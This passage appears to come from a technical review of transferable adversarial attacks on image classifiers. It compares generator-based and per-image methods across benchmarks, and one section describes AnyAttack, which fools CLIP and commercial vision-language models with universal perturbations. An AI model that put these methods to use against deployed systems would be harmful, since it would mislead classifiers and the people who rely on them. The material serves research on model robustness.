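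The table gives targeted success with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, averaged over three classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft. The third column gives the score an attack would get by making the classifier return the same label for every picture, whatever the target.

| Dataset | Classes | Same label every time | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 9.4% |
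| Cars | 196 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 12.1% |
| Aircraft | 100 | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| SVHN | 10 | 10.0% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 19.3% |

CD-MTA clearly steers the classifiers on birds, cars and aircraft, but on average it fails on at least five out of six pictures. Its highest success rate was 21.1%, on one of the aircraft classifiers. Training against three surrogates at once raised the success rate by 4 to 5 points on these datasets and by about 10 points on the new ImageNet classes.

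The results on the ten-class datasets are not good evidence that either method controls the label. CGNC's rates of about 10% are what one would expect if its perturbations did not depend on the target class. CD-MTA is less than 2 points above that level on CIFAR-10 and below it on STL-10.

ImageNet also contains many of the things in these datasets, including birds, cars and aircraft. The surrogate had never learned to separate 200 bird species the way the attacked model had, but it had useful features for birds. SVHN's house numbers are the best test of a class unfamiliar to both the surrogate and the generator. On SVHN, CD-MTA reached 15.7% to 19.3%, depending on the surrogate, which suggests that such attacks are possible but still unreliable.

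### A generator trained on web images

*AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) trained a generator to attack vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. CLIP's image encoder summarises a target picture, and the generator turns the summary into noise that the attacker can add to any other picture. The generator never receives that other picture, so the noise is in effect a universal perturbation for one target. Training used the 400 million web images of LAION-400M without labels, and the loss rewarded noise that made CLIP's summary of an unrelated picture match the target's summary more closely than those of other pictures in the batch. One test measured how often another CLIP model of similar size matched attacked pictures with the target's captions, and vice versa. At a budget of 16, AnyAttack averaged 35.9% after fine-tuning with two extra surrogates, while the best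 per-image attack averaged 20.9%. Without the extra surrogates, AnyAttack's lead was only about 5 points. In another test, with 100 target pictures, two commercial models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, judged the target's caption at least partly relevant to the attacked picture in 31% and 38% of cases, compared with at most 5% and 28% for the per-image attacks.

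## Whether generators transfer better than per-image attacks

Papers on generators often claim that generators transfer better than per-image attacks. In the TTP paper, Naseer and colleagues call generative methods "far superior" for targeted attacks. When transferred from VGG-19 to a WideResNet, TTP succeeded 32.63% of the time, about 16 times the 2.01% rate of the best per-image attack they tried.

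Whether generators transfer better than per-image attacks depends on the per-image attack used for comparison, how many steps it gets, the surrogate each method uses and the unseen models they attack. On ImageNet, generators easily beat the usual per-image baselines but not the best recent attacks. The evidence for generators is stronger on classifiers for other datasets, though researchers have compared them with fewer rival attacks there.

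### Untargeted attacks in the 2026 benchmark

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues is the broadest comparison. It uses 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, resized to 224 pixels, and a perturbation budget of 16. Untargeted per-image attacks take 10 steps of 1.6, just enough to reach the budget. When ResNet-50 is the surrogate, the seven unseen, undefended models are three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four vision transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin).

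The averages below give the error rate under attack across the seven undefended unseen models. The benchmark's published averages also include the surrogate and five defences.

| Attack | Kind | Convolutional | Transformers | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | per-image | 49.6% | 22.8% | 34.3% |
| DIM | per-image | 64.8% | 40.5% | 50.9% |
| GRA | per-image | 83.3% | 63.0% | 71.7% |
| MEF | per-image | 93.6% | 81.6% | 86.7% |
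| DRA | per-image, retuned surrogate | 96.5% | 82.0% | 88.2% |
| OPS | per-image | 98.7% | 94.8% | 96.5% |
| dSVA | generator | 90.0% | 53.0% | 68.9% |
| CDA | generator | 97.8% | 60.8% | 76.7% |
| LTP | generator | 99.0% | 78.9% | 87.5% |

LTP does far better than MI-FGSM or DIM. GRA, which averages gradients from several points around the current picture, is 16 points behind LTP but ahead of dSVA. MEF, which looks for perturbations that still work when changed slightly, and DRA, which retunes the surrogate before attacking it, do about as well as LTP. With only 1,000 pictures, a rate near 87% has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the order of LTP, MEF and DRA means little. OPS, which combines random image transformations with random perturbations, beats LTP by 9 points.

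A paper could therefore report that generators beat per-image attacks by 53 points or trail them by 9, depending only on which per-image attack it chose. Some newer attacks are also weak baselines. AI-FGTM, a later variant of MI-FGSM, averages 31.5%, below MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues found several such cases and blame unfair comparisons in the original papers.

The comparison also depends on which unseen models are tested. LTP and OPS both succeed on about 99% of pictures against convolutional networks and differ only on the transformers. OPS stays above 90% on all four transformers, while LTP reaches 98.4% on Visformer and 94.1% on Swin but 69.7% on PiT and 53.5% on ViT. CDA does even worse on PiT and ViT, at 44.6% and 38.3%.

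Simple per-image attacks, like generators, do badly on transformers. Even when MI-FGSM attacked four convolutional surrogates at once, its success rate averaged only 54.4% on the four transformers, well below LTP's with a single surrogate. An attacker who expects the target to be a transformer can also use one as the surrogate. LL2S, a per-image attack designed for transformers, used ViT as its surrogate and reached 80.6% on PiT and 92.7% on Swin. The three convolutional networks still mislabeled 79.1% to 91.3% of its images.

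Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons between categories of attack may mislead, because the categories aren't mutually exclusive. An attacker can combine momentum, image transformations and a retuned surrogate in one attack, and could in principle also use DRA's retuned surrogate to train a generator with LTP's loss. LTP's tie with DRA compares two complete methods, so it can't show whether a generator or a per-image attack makes better use of the same surrogate.

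### Which surrogate the generators used

The benchmark's default surrogate is ResNet-50, but its generator tables don't name the surrogate used. The results suggest that at least some of the generators were trained against a different one.

An attack normally works best on its own surrogate, and the per-image attacks in the benchmark usually fool theirs, ResNet-50, on more than 95% of pictures. The generator GE-AdvGAN fooled ResNet-50 on only 68.1% of pictures, but VGG-16 on 90.1% and MobileNet-v2 on 90.3%. Another generator, ADA, fooled ResNet-50 on 71.7% and VGG-16 on 89.4%. dSVA's result on ResNet-50 is easy to explain, because its surrogates are the transformers DINO and MAE.

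LTP and CDA score too close to 100% on convolutional networks for us to identify their surrogates this way. None of the five surrogates in Nakka and Salzmann's main LTP experiments was a ResNet-50, so if the benchmark used one of their published generators, LTP may have had a better surrogate than the per-image attacks. That generator may even have been trained against VGG-16 or Inception-v3, which count as unseen models in the average above. Leaving out either one lowers LTP's average only to about 86%, so this would not explain its lead over MI-FGSM. But a difference in surrogates could easily determine which attack scores higher when the gap is smaller, as it is between LTP and MEF.

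### The same attacks on ImageNet and elsewhere

In the study that introduced BIA, Zhang and colleagues used the same surrogates for generators and per-image attacks, and ran the per-image attacks for 100 steps instead of 10. The table shows accuracy after the attack, at a perturbation budget of 10. Their ImageNet averages include the surrogate among seven models, so the table adds averages for the six unseen models alone. SSP is a per-image attack on intermediate features.

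| Attack | VGG-16 surrogate, all seven | VGG-16 surrogate, six unseen | DenseNet-169 surrogate, all seven | DenseNet-169 surrogate, six unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.17% | 74.8% | 74.17% | 73.9% |
| PGD | 39.08% | 45.2% | 34.63% | 39.6% |
| SSP | 27.68% | 32.1% | 14.19% | 16.3% |
| DIM | 18.59% | 21.1% | 11.43% | 12.5% |
| CDA | 32.01% | 37.3% | 12.39% | 14.4% |
| BIA | 24.86% | 28.7% | 12.05% | 13.0% |
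| BIA with attention | 19.60% | 22.7% | 7.34% | 8.0% |
| BIA with random normalisation | 17.87% | 20.6% | 7.36% | 7.9% |

With VGG-16 as the surrogate, DIM, a per-image attack from 2018, transfers about as well as the best of these generators. On the six unseen models, it beats CDA by 16 points and plain BIA by nearly 8, and it also does better than LTP (25.7%) and FACL-Attack (22.7%). Only BIA with random normalisation beats DIM, by a small margin.

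Switching from VGG-16 to DenseNet-169 helps the generators much more than it helps DIM. It lowers accuracy on unseen models by a further 23 points for CDA and 16 for BIA, but only 9 for DIM. With DenseNet-169, plain BIA nearly ties with DIM, and both BIA variants beat DIM by more than 4 points.

Most of the generators' remaining weakness is on one model, Inception-v3. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, plain BIA reduces Inception-v3's accuracy to 38.58%, while DIM reduces it to 21.44%. BIA does better on the other five unseen models, reducing average accuracy to 7.9%, compared with 10.7% for DIM. Inception-v3 takes images 299 pixels wide, but the generators were trained only on images 224 pixels wide. This may have put them at a disadvantage, since DIM computes its perturbation at whatever size the model needs.

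DIM's result on Inception-v3 also suggests that the 2026 benchmark makes DIM look weaker than it is. The drop in accuracy implies that DIM caused Inception-v3 to misclassify at least 72% of the pictures it had classified correctly. In the benchmark, Inception-v3 mislabeled only 57.1% of the pictures DIM had altered, even with the larger budget of 16. The two studies used different surrogates, and DenseNet-169 may be the better one. But Zhang and colleagues also gave DIM ten times as many steps, each more than twice as large, so the effects of its random resizing had far more steps over which to average out.

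The picture changes on datasets that the surrogate never learned. On the bird, car and aircraft classifiers, whose accuracy is 90.85% without an attack, DIM does worse than both generators with every surrogate:

| Surrogate | DIM | SSP | CDA | BIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.49% | 66.49% | 69.94% | 51.07% |
| VGG-19 | 72.02% | 67.65% | 63.64% | 58.71% |
| ResNet-152 | 64.96% | 66.51% | 57.36% | 47.08% |
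| DenseNet-169 | 68.06% | 48.65% | 61.91% | 29.23% |

Comparing DIM with BIA doesn't isolate the effect of the generator, because DIM attacks class scores and BIA attacks features. SSP also attacks features, so it is a closer match for BIA. SSP beats CDA with two of the four surrogates, so attacking features can matter more than having a generator. BIA led SSP by only about 3 points on the unseen ImageNet models, but here it beats SSP with all four surrogates, by 9 to 19 points. The generator therefore seems to help on these datasets, although SSP's loss isn't identical to BIA's and SSP has no random resizing.

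The order is mostly the same on the coarse-grained datasets, but the gaps are smaller. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, mean accuracy is 71.55% after DIM, 65.97% after CDA and 59.94% after BIA. With VGG-19, however, DIM beats CDA by 3 points.

The 2026 benchmark includes only ImageNet models, so it doesn't test whether OPS, MEF or DRA would also beat generators on birds and aircraft. DIM does well on ImageNet but badly on these datasets, so a high ImageNet score doesn't reliably predict a high score on them.

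### Targeted attacks that stopped too early

The number of steps matters even more for targeted attacks. Untargeted attacks reach nearly their full transfer within 20 steps, but targeted ones keep improving for much longer. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argue in *On Success and Simplicity* that per-image attacks had a worse reputation than they deserved because researchers usually stopped them after 20 steps or fewer.

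They combined momentum, DIM's random resizing and gradient smoothing. Random resizing was essential and produced substantial targeted transfer by itself, whereas momentum or smoothing alone made little difference.

They also changed the loss. With cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to the target's logit is p_t − 1, where p_t is the surrogate's probability for the target class, so the signal almost disappears once the surrogate is convinced. The Logit attack instead minimises

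L = −z(x')_t

and its derivative is always −1. The attack therefore keeps raising the target's logit long after the surrogate has assigned the target class.

This explanation is probably incomplete. In the momentum formula that Zhao, Liu and Larson give, the attack divides every gradient by its own size, and the final step uses only the sign. A gradient that merely shrinks should then have the same effect as before. The two losses also differ in direction, however. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the pixels, the cross-entropy gradient is

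∇J = −(1 − p_t) · ( ∇z_t − Σ_(j≠t) q_j ∇z_j ), with q_j = p_j / (1 − p_t)

The factor 1 − p_t affects only the gradient's size. The part in the large brackets shows that cross-entropy raises the target's logit relative to those of the other classes that score highest on the surrogate, while the Logit attack raises only the target's logit. Different classes may score highest on an unseen model, so lowering the surrogate's top classes may not help the attack transfer.

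They tested both losses on 1,000 pictures at a budget of 16. The table gives targeted success after 20, 100 and 300 steps.

| Surrogate | Unseen model | Cross-entropy | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 26.9%, 39.4%, 42.6% | 29.3%, 63.3%, 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 17.3%, 27.3%, 30.4% | 24.0%, 55.7%, 62.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 13.1%, 17.3%, 19.4% | 17.2%, 39.7%, 43.7% |
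| VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | 0.5%, 0.3%, 0.1% | 3.6%, 11.7%, 13.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 2.4%, 3.8%, 4.1% | 3.0%, 7.2%, 9.4% |

When attacks are transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the two losses perform almost equally after 20 steps but are 30 points apart after 300. Stopping early can even change which loss ranks higher. In a test with several surrogates similar to the unseen model, a more complicated loss called Po+Trip beat cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 steps, but lost by 84.4% to 87.7% after 100.

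Po+Trip was also the strongest per-image attack in TTP's main comparison. There it reached 19.43% from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and TTP reached 81.64%. Zhao, Liu and Larson reran TTP against the Logit attack on the same ten target classes, with 300 steps for Logit:

| Surrogate | Unseen model | TTP, budget 16 | Logit, budget 16 | TTP, budget 8 | Logit, budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 79.6% | 75.9% | 37.5% | 44.5% |
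| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 78.6% | 72.5% | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| Four ResNets | DenseNet-121 | 92.9% | 99.4% | 63.2% | 92.6% |
| Four ResNets | VGG-16 | 89.6% | 97.7% | 66.2% | 87.0% |

Logit, a better per-image attack, cut TTP's lead on DenseNet-121 from 62 points to 4. TTP still wins both comparisons with a single surrogate at a budget of 16, so the claim in Zhao, Liu and Larson's abstract that Logit beats the resource-intensive attacks is too broad. Logit wins with four surrogates and, on DenseNet-121, at a budget of 8. Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest that TTP needs a large enough budget to draw recognisable patterns of the target class. If they used generators trained for a budget of 16, retraining for 8 might recover some of the performance TTP lost at the smaller budget.

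The Logit attack also works well with both surrogates in this comparison. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it reached only 13.2% on DenseNet-121, whereas TTP reached 45.77% with VGG-19 as the surrogate. The figures are for different target classes and slightly different networks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a generator helps most when the surrogate is poor.

Per-image attacks have improved further since then. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) takes a finished targeted example and fine-tunes it using intermediate features, a method related to Huang and colleagues' intermediate-level attack. When the original attack used cross-entropy, fine-tuning raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 30.5% to 60.2% for examples made on ResNet-50, and from 11.3% to 50.3% for examples made on DenseNet-121. Stronger attacks gained less. The Logit attack improved by about 10 points from ResNet-50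 to DenseNet-121, although its success rate on Inception-v3 nearly doubled.

### Targeted attacks in the benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran targeted per-image attacks for 300 steps. The table shows the average over the seven undefended unseen models and the published average, which also covers the surrogate and the defences.

| Attack | Kind | Seven unseen models | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
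| L2T | per-image | 77.6% | 56.6% |
| M3D | generator | 61.9% | 46.8% |
| Everywhere | per-image | 54.0% | 41.3% |
| CFM | per-image | 47.6% | 37.7% |
| TTP | generator | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| AIM | generator | 28.7% | 23.2% |
| Logit | per-image | 14.6% | 14.8% |

L2T, a per-image attack, learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step. It beats M3D on every unseen model except VGG-16, with the widest gap on PiT (75.3% against 35.8%). M3D beats every other per-image attack in the table. OPS, the best untargeted attack, averages only 23.7% on these models when it has to make them predict a chosen class, so no single per-image attack is the right baseline for every generator.

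Logit's low score doesn't fit well with the earlier results. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, the benchmark reports 22.8%, compared with 62.7% in the original experiments at the same budget and number of steps. It also reports only 57.2% on the surrogate, where several other per-image attacks reach 100%. The benchmark runs attacks with a new loss on top of MI-FGSM by default, so it may have run Logit without the random resizing that the original paper found essential. Different ResNet-50 weights could also have contributed.

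TTP's score has a similar problem. In its original results, TTP hit the target on 97.02% of pictures with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but the benchmark reports 71.1% on ResNet-50. That is close to the 68.72% TTP originally achieved on ResNet-50 with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, which again suggests that the benchmark used a different surrogate or different weights. Each picture in the benchmark also has its own target label, while TTP and M3D need a separate generator for each class, and the benchmark paper doesn't explain how it handled this. M3D's threefold lead over Logit is therefore weak evidence that generators are better at targeted attacks.

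### The cost of training

A generator takes little compute to run, but it must first be trained. Generator training and per-image attacks both use most of their compute to pass images through the surrogate and calculate gradients, so a fair comparison can start by counting those passes.

CDA trains for 10 epochs on about 80,000 paintings, which takes

80,000 × 10 = 800,000 passes

With the same number of passes, about 800,000, a 10-step attack could perturb 80,000 pictures and a 300-step attack about 2,700. An attacker with fewer pictures than that would need fewer passes to attack each one separately than to train a generator. BIA trains on about 1.2 million pictures, using each once. TTP trains for 20 epochs on 50,000 pictures and also perturbs an augmented copy of each, so it needs about 2 million passes for one target class.

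| Generator | Training passes | Pictures at 10 steps | Pictures at 100 steps | Pictures at 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA, paintings | 800,000 | 80,000 | 8,000 | 2,700 |
| BIA, ImageNet | 1,200,000 | 120,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| TTP, one target class | 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 |

These figures slightly understate the generators' compute, because they leave out the work of training the generator itself and of running clean or target-class pictures through the surrogate. But the number of steps can greatly understate the compute of a per-image attack, since some attacks, such as GRA and OPS, compute several gradients in each step. With 20 gradients per step, a 10-step attack needs 200 passes per picture, and CDA's training would take as many passes as attacking only 4,000 pictures.

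Measured times give a similar result for TTP. Zhao, Liu and Larson needed about 3 seconds per picture for 300 steps on an older graphics card. At that speed, the Logit attack could process nearly 16,000 pictures in the 13.1 hours that Sun and colleagues needed to train one TTP generator. The hardware differed, so this is only a rough estimate, but for a few hundred pictures, training a generator for a single target class clearly takes much longer than attacking each picture separately.

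The results don't show how MI-FGSM or DIM would perform with as much computation as a generator. A simple 10-step attack on all 1,000 benchmark images takes 10,000 passes, an eightieth of what CDA's training takes. Equal computation would allow 800 passes per image, or 80 gradients in each of the 10 steps. Wang and colleagues ask future papers to report how much computation their attacks use, because many recent attacks improve transfer by using more computation.

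Time per image sometimes matters more to an attacker than total computation. At GAP's 0.28 milliseconds per image, a generator trained days earlier could keep up with live video, while an attack that takes 3 seconds per frame could not. But if the attacker can wait, this speed is no reason to prefer a generator.

### Metrics, weights and saved pictures

Several smaller choices can also make one kind of attack look better than it is.

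- **Metrics.** The share of labels that were wrong before the attack differs between studies. It was about 26% in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet test, but it must have been far lower for ViT in the benchmark, where only 7.5% of labels were wrong even after I-FGSM. The same error rate in these two studies would mean different amounts of damage. Averages that include the surrogate add another distortion, especially for attacks that transfer badly.
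- **Target classes.** Zhao, Liu and Larson varied how likely the model initially considered the target. For the second most likely class, cross-entropy beat Logit by 89.9% to 83.8%. For the least likely of the 1,000 classes, it lost by 25.1% to 52.8%. A paper that chooses easy targets can therefore pick the wrong winner.
- **Model weights.** Two networks called "ResNet-50" may have different weights. Torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained models, now offers ResNets trained with stronger data augmentation, which are harder to fool. Wang and colleagues recommend these newer weights. A generator published before the update trained against the older ones, so testing it on the new ResNet-50 is really a test of transfer. A per-image attack computed today can use the new weights directly, and a fair test would retrain the generator on them too.
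- **Saved pictures.** Researchers often pass adversarial pictures to the unseen model as floating-point numbers, without saving them. An ordinary picture file stores whole numbers. If an attack changes a pixel value from 120 to 121.6, a PNG file stores 122. With a budget of 16, rounding moves each value by at most half a unit, so it probably has little effect on a strong perturbation. JPEG compression also discards fine detail and can change values by much more. Wang and colleagues recommend saving pictures in either format before testing, but a score after JPEG isn't directly comparable with one after PNG.

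## Why a learned generator can transfer better

A generator can never beat the best perturbation for each image on the surrogate, because a thorough search within the same perturbation budget would find the generator's perturbation or a stronger one. So if generators transfer better than per-image attacks, the advantage must come from what the generator's network can't express or doesn't learn, unless the per-image attacks searched badly.

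*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes the general technique of training a model to predict the solutions to many similar problems instead of solving each one separately. This can be orders of magnitude faster, but a single network usually misses the exact optimum for any particular problem. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) treats this shortfall, the "amortization gap", as a drawback. It might help a perturbation generator transfer, though, because the perturbations the generator misses may be the ones that work only on the surrogate.

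The usual explanation is that training a generator averages over many images. *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* says generators transfer well because they use the whole data distribution, whereas a per-image attack fits one image. If the surrogate has the same weakness on thousands of images, other classifiers probably share it, but a weakness on a single image is more likely an accident. Training one set of weights on all the images reinforces the common weaknesses, while the accidental ones mostly cancel out.

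### A linear example

An invented model shows how this could work. Suppose that a small perturbation δ raises the surrogate's loss on picture i by g_i · δ, where the gradient g_i has two parts:

g_i = s + n_i

The shared part s has length 1 and is the same for every image and every model. The image-specific part n_i has length 3, is perpendicular to s, and is unrelated to the unseen model. The budget limits the overall length of δ to 1, instead of limiting each pixel, to keep the geometry simple.

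A per-image attack points δ along g_i, so its gain on the surrogate is the length of g_i, √(1² + 3²) = 3.16. On the unseen model, only the component of δ along s counts, so the gain is 1/3.16 = 0.32. A perturbation along s gains 1 on both models, which is about a third of the per-image attack's gain on the surrogate and about three times its gain on the unseen model.

The attacker doesn't know s but can estimate it by averaging gradients. If the image-specific parts of N pictures are perpendicular to each other, their average has length 3/√N, and a perturbation along the averaged gradient gains 1/√(1 + 9/N) on the unseen model.

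| Gradient that δ follows | Gain on the surrogate | Gain on the unseen model |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked picture's own | 3.16 | 0.32 |
| Average over 9 other pictures | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Average over 100 other pictures | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| The shared part alone | 1 | 1 |

A generator receives the picture, so it could in principle learn to predict n_i from it instead of averaging. If it predicted n_i perfectly, it would reproduce the first row, including the poor transfer. The explanation therefore holds only if the image-specific part is hard to learn.

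Real classifiers have directions that change the labels of many pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that pushes each picture over the boundary of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, and found that most of these perturbations lie close to a subspace with relatively few dimensions. A random direction within the 100 main dimensions changed nearly 38% of labels on new pictures, compared with 10% for a random direction in the whole space. A universal pattern of the same length, optimised in the usual way, changed 85%. Adding up the per-image perturbations changed far fewer labels than the optimised pattern, so real networks are more complicated than the linear example, where adding would be enough.

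### Quirks that survive averaging

CaffeNet's subspace captures what that network's weaknesses have in common across images. Other networks may not have the same weaknesses, and averaging over images can't separate shared weaknesses from those specific to CaffeNet.

Suppose the surrogate's gradient has a third part, q, which has length 2 and is the same on every picture but absent from the unseen model:

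g_i = s + q + n_i

The per-image attack now gains 3.74 on the surrogate and 0.27 on the unseen model. Averaging over infinitely many pictures removes n_i but leaves s + q, which gains 2.24 on the surrogate and 0.45 on the unseen model. Averaging therefore improves the unseen gain, but can't raise it to 1 because q remains.

The universal patterns show this kind of loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a pattern on ResNet-152 and tested it on new pictures, where it changed 84.0% of ResNet-152's labels but only 47.0% of VGG-16's. Because the 84.0% was already measured on new pictures, the 37-point drop can't come from overfitting to individual pictures and must come from differences between the two networks that hold across pictures.

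Using several surrogates is one remedy. In the example, averaging over four surrogates whose quirks are perpendicular to each other shrinks the average quirk from 2 to 1 and raises the unseen gain from 0.45 to 0.71. This is consistent with TTP's large improvement when it was trained against four networks from one family. M3D's bound concerns the same problem, since it depends on how much models disagree.

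### Averaging within one picture

If averaging improves transfer, per-image attacks should benefit from it too. Wang and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that attacks transfer better when they average gradients over nearby points or over transformed copies of the image. Averaging over several resized copies (DEM) instead of using one (DIM) raises the average error rate on the seven undefended unseen models from 51% to 76%.

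Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks*, tested the link more directly. They made targeted perturbations on DenseNet-121 with two per-image attacks, plain I-FGSM and a version with random resizing, gradient smoothing and momentum. They then added each perturbation to all the other pictures and counted how often DenseNet-121 returned the target class. The second attack, already known to transfer better to other models, also produced perturbations that worked on more pictures. Its perturbations also made the intermediate features of different pictures more alike, which suggests that they outweighed the original content.

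This is a correlation between two properties of two attacks, and random resizing could improve both without one causing the other. Wei and colleagues later built an attack that makes a perturbation work on random crops of the same picture, and report a 12-point improvement over earlier attacks. In the 2026 benchmark, however, it averages only about 5% on the seven models. Wang and colleagues may have run it without the original's random resizing.

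*Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2024) extends this idea by proposing that strong enough transformations of one picture can replace a collection of different pictures. A generator would then be only one of several ways to average, which could explain why the best per-image attacks match or beat generators on ImageNet. The proposal explains less well why BIA clearly outperforms per-image attacks on birds, cars and aircraft. This may be because the transformed copies of a picture all share that picture's peculiarities, which matter more when the unseen model has learned a different task.

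### The same loss with and without a generator

LTP and BIA use different losses from most per-image attacks, so their transfer might have little to do with the generator. The best test of this is in the supplement to the LTP paper, where Nakka and Salzmann optimised their feature-separation loss in two ways, by training a generator on ImageNet and by running PGD on each picture. PGD took 10 steps of size 2, and both attacks had a budget of 10. The table gives fooling rates on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, with the rates for unseen models averaged over four models.

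| Surrogate | PGD, on the surrogate | Generator, on the surrogate | PGD, unseen models | Generator, unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.4% | 99.3% | 41.7% | 71.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 99.4% | 99.7% | 43.4% | 90.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 94.1% | 99.5% | 37.7% | 94.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 55.7% | 94.9% |
| SqueezeNet | 99.7% | 99.7% | 30.5% | 83.0% |

The generator transfers better by 45 points on average, so the loss alone can't explain LTP's success. Changing the loss while keeping a generator makes much less difference, as LTP beat GAP by about 13 points on average.

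The results on the surrogates fit the averaging explanation less well. In the linear example, the perturbation that transfers best is much weaker on the surrogate, but here the generator does at least as well as PGD on every surrogate. For four of them this may be a ceiling effect, because both attacks change almost every label. That doesn't explain Inception-v3, where the generator leads by more than 5 points. Either PGD didn't find the largest possible change in the features, or the largest change isn't the one most likely to alter the label. The fooling rates can't distinguish these two explanations, but comparing the loss values would.

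Poor optimisation is a plausible reason, because the feature loss is awkward for PGD. It measures the distance from the clean picture's features, so at the clean picture both the loss and its gradient are zero. The attack needs a random starting point to move at all. For a small perturbation δ, the gradient is then roughly

∇L ≈ 2JᵀJδ

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. The first steps therefore amplify whatever feature changes the random noise happened to cause, and ten steps may be too few to overcome a bad start. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, since its gradient at the clean picture is usually not zero.

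Training the generator also took about 24 times as many passes through the surrogate as running PGD. The generator trained on about 1.2 million pictures, while PGD made 10 passes for each of 5,000 pictures, or 50,000 in total.

SSP, a stronger per-image attack on features, came within about 3 points of BIA on the unseen ImageNet models when Zhang and colleagues ran it for 100 steps. SSP and BIA use different losses, so this comparison doesn't repeat the LTP test, but it suggests that much of the 45-point gap comes from the weakness of ten-step PGD.

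The choice of feature loss also matters a lot for per-image attacks. Dispersion reduction (DR), another attack that Zhang and colleagues ran for 100 steps, tries to make a layer's activations as uniform as possible. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, mean accuracy on the birds, cars and aircraft was 80.84% after DR, 48.65% after SSP and 29.23% after BIA. Switching from DR to SSP lowered accuracy by 32 points, while switching from SSP to the generator lowered it by another 19. Someone who compared BIA only with DR would credit the generator with a gain that came mostly from the loss.

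### More training pictures

A generator may transfer better because it trains on thousands or millions of pictures and so has more information. Averaging also requires many pictures, but if averaging is the explanation, the benefit of adding more should level off once the image-specific parts have cancelled out.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues varied only the number of pictures used to compute a universal pattern. A pattern computed on 500 pictures changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on new pictures, and one computed on 10,000 changed 78.9%. The benefit of more pictures levels off much more slowly here than in the linear example, where 100 pictures are nearly enough. But these tests used the same network that the pattern was computed on, so they measure generalisation to new pictures, not transfer to new models.

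There is only weak evidence that training on more than some tens of thousands of pictures improves transfer. Nakka and Salzmann trained LTP for one pass over 1.2 million ImageNet photographs or for ten passes over 40,000 comics. The comics generators received about a third as many updates, but they had a higher average fooling rate on unseen ImageNet models (90.8% compared with 86.8%). This shows that an attacker can do without the extra pictures, but not that they are useless, because comics may be better training pictures for other reasons, such as their strong outlines and colours.

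In CDA, generators trained on comics transferred better than those trained on all of ImageNet in three of the six pairings of surrogate and unseen model, and worse in the other three.

Zhang and colleagues stress the need for a large training set because BIA transferred poorly to CIFAR after training on 5,794 bird pictures. But they also replaced the ImageNet surrogate with a bird classifier, and either change could have caused the poor transfer. A fairer test would keep the ImageNet surrogate and train on 5,794 ImageNet pictures.

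Adding variety to a large training set doesn't necessarily help either. Ordinary data augmentation weakened BIA by 3.6 points on the bird, car and aircraft datasets when VGG-19 was the surrogate. With 1.2 million training images, there may have been little left to average out.

### What the network tends to produce

A generator's architecture could also improve transfer, even without averaging. Convolutional layers apply the same small filters everywhere in a picture, so they produce repeated textures more readily than arbitrary noise. Other classifiers may be sensitive to such textures. PGD, by contrast, can set every pixel independently, including in ways that exploit fine details of the surrogate.

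An appendix to the BIA paper examines what each part of the generator does, which few papers on these attacks do. Zhang and colleagues passed a picture through a generator trained against ResNet-152 and displayed the average activation after each block. The downsampling blocks first extracted the picture's main features, with no obvious noise. The residual blocks then added the noise gradually, which Zhang and colleagues compare to the steps of an iterative attack. Finally, the upsampling blocks turned the result back into a picture. Because the residual blocks seem to suppress or reverse the features that the downsampling blocks extract, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the downsampling blocks are essential for transfer.

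If the generator works like an iterative attack, it has learned an update rule that applies to images in general, which would be more flexible than one fixed pattern. But the evidence is a few feature maps that change gradually from one block to the next. Residual blocks would be expected to produce gradual change anyway, since each adds a correction to its input. Removing the blocks one at a time and measuring transfer would be a better test.

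The same appendix compares the standard generator with those trained using random normalisation or attention. A map marks every position where the newer generator's average activation is higher, and these positions fall mostly on the body of an aeroplane. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the modules direct the attack to the object. However, the networks were trained separately, so their activations may be on different scales, and the map marks tiny differences the same way as large ones.

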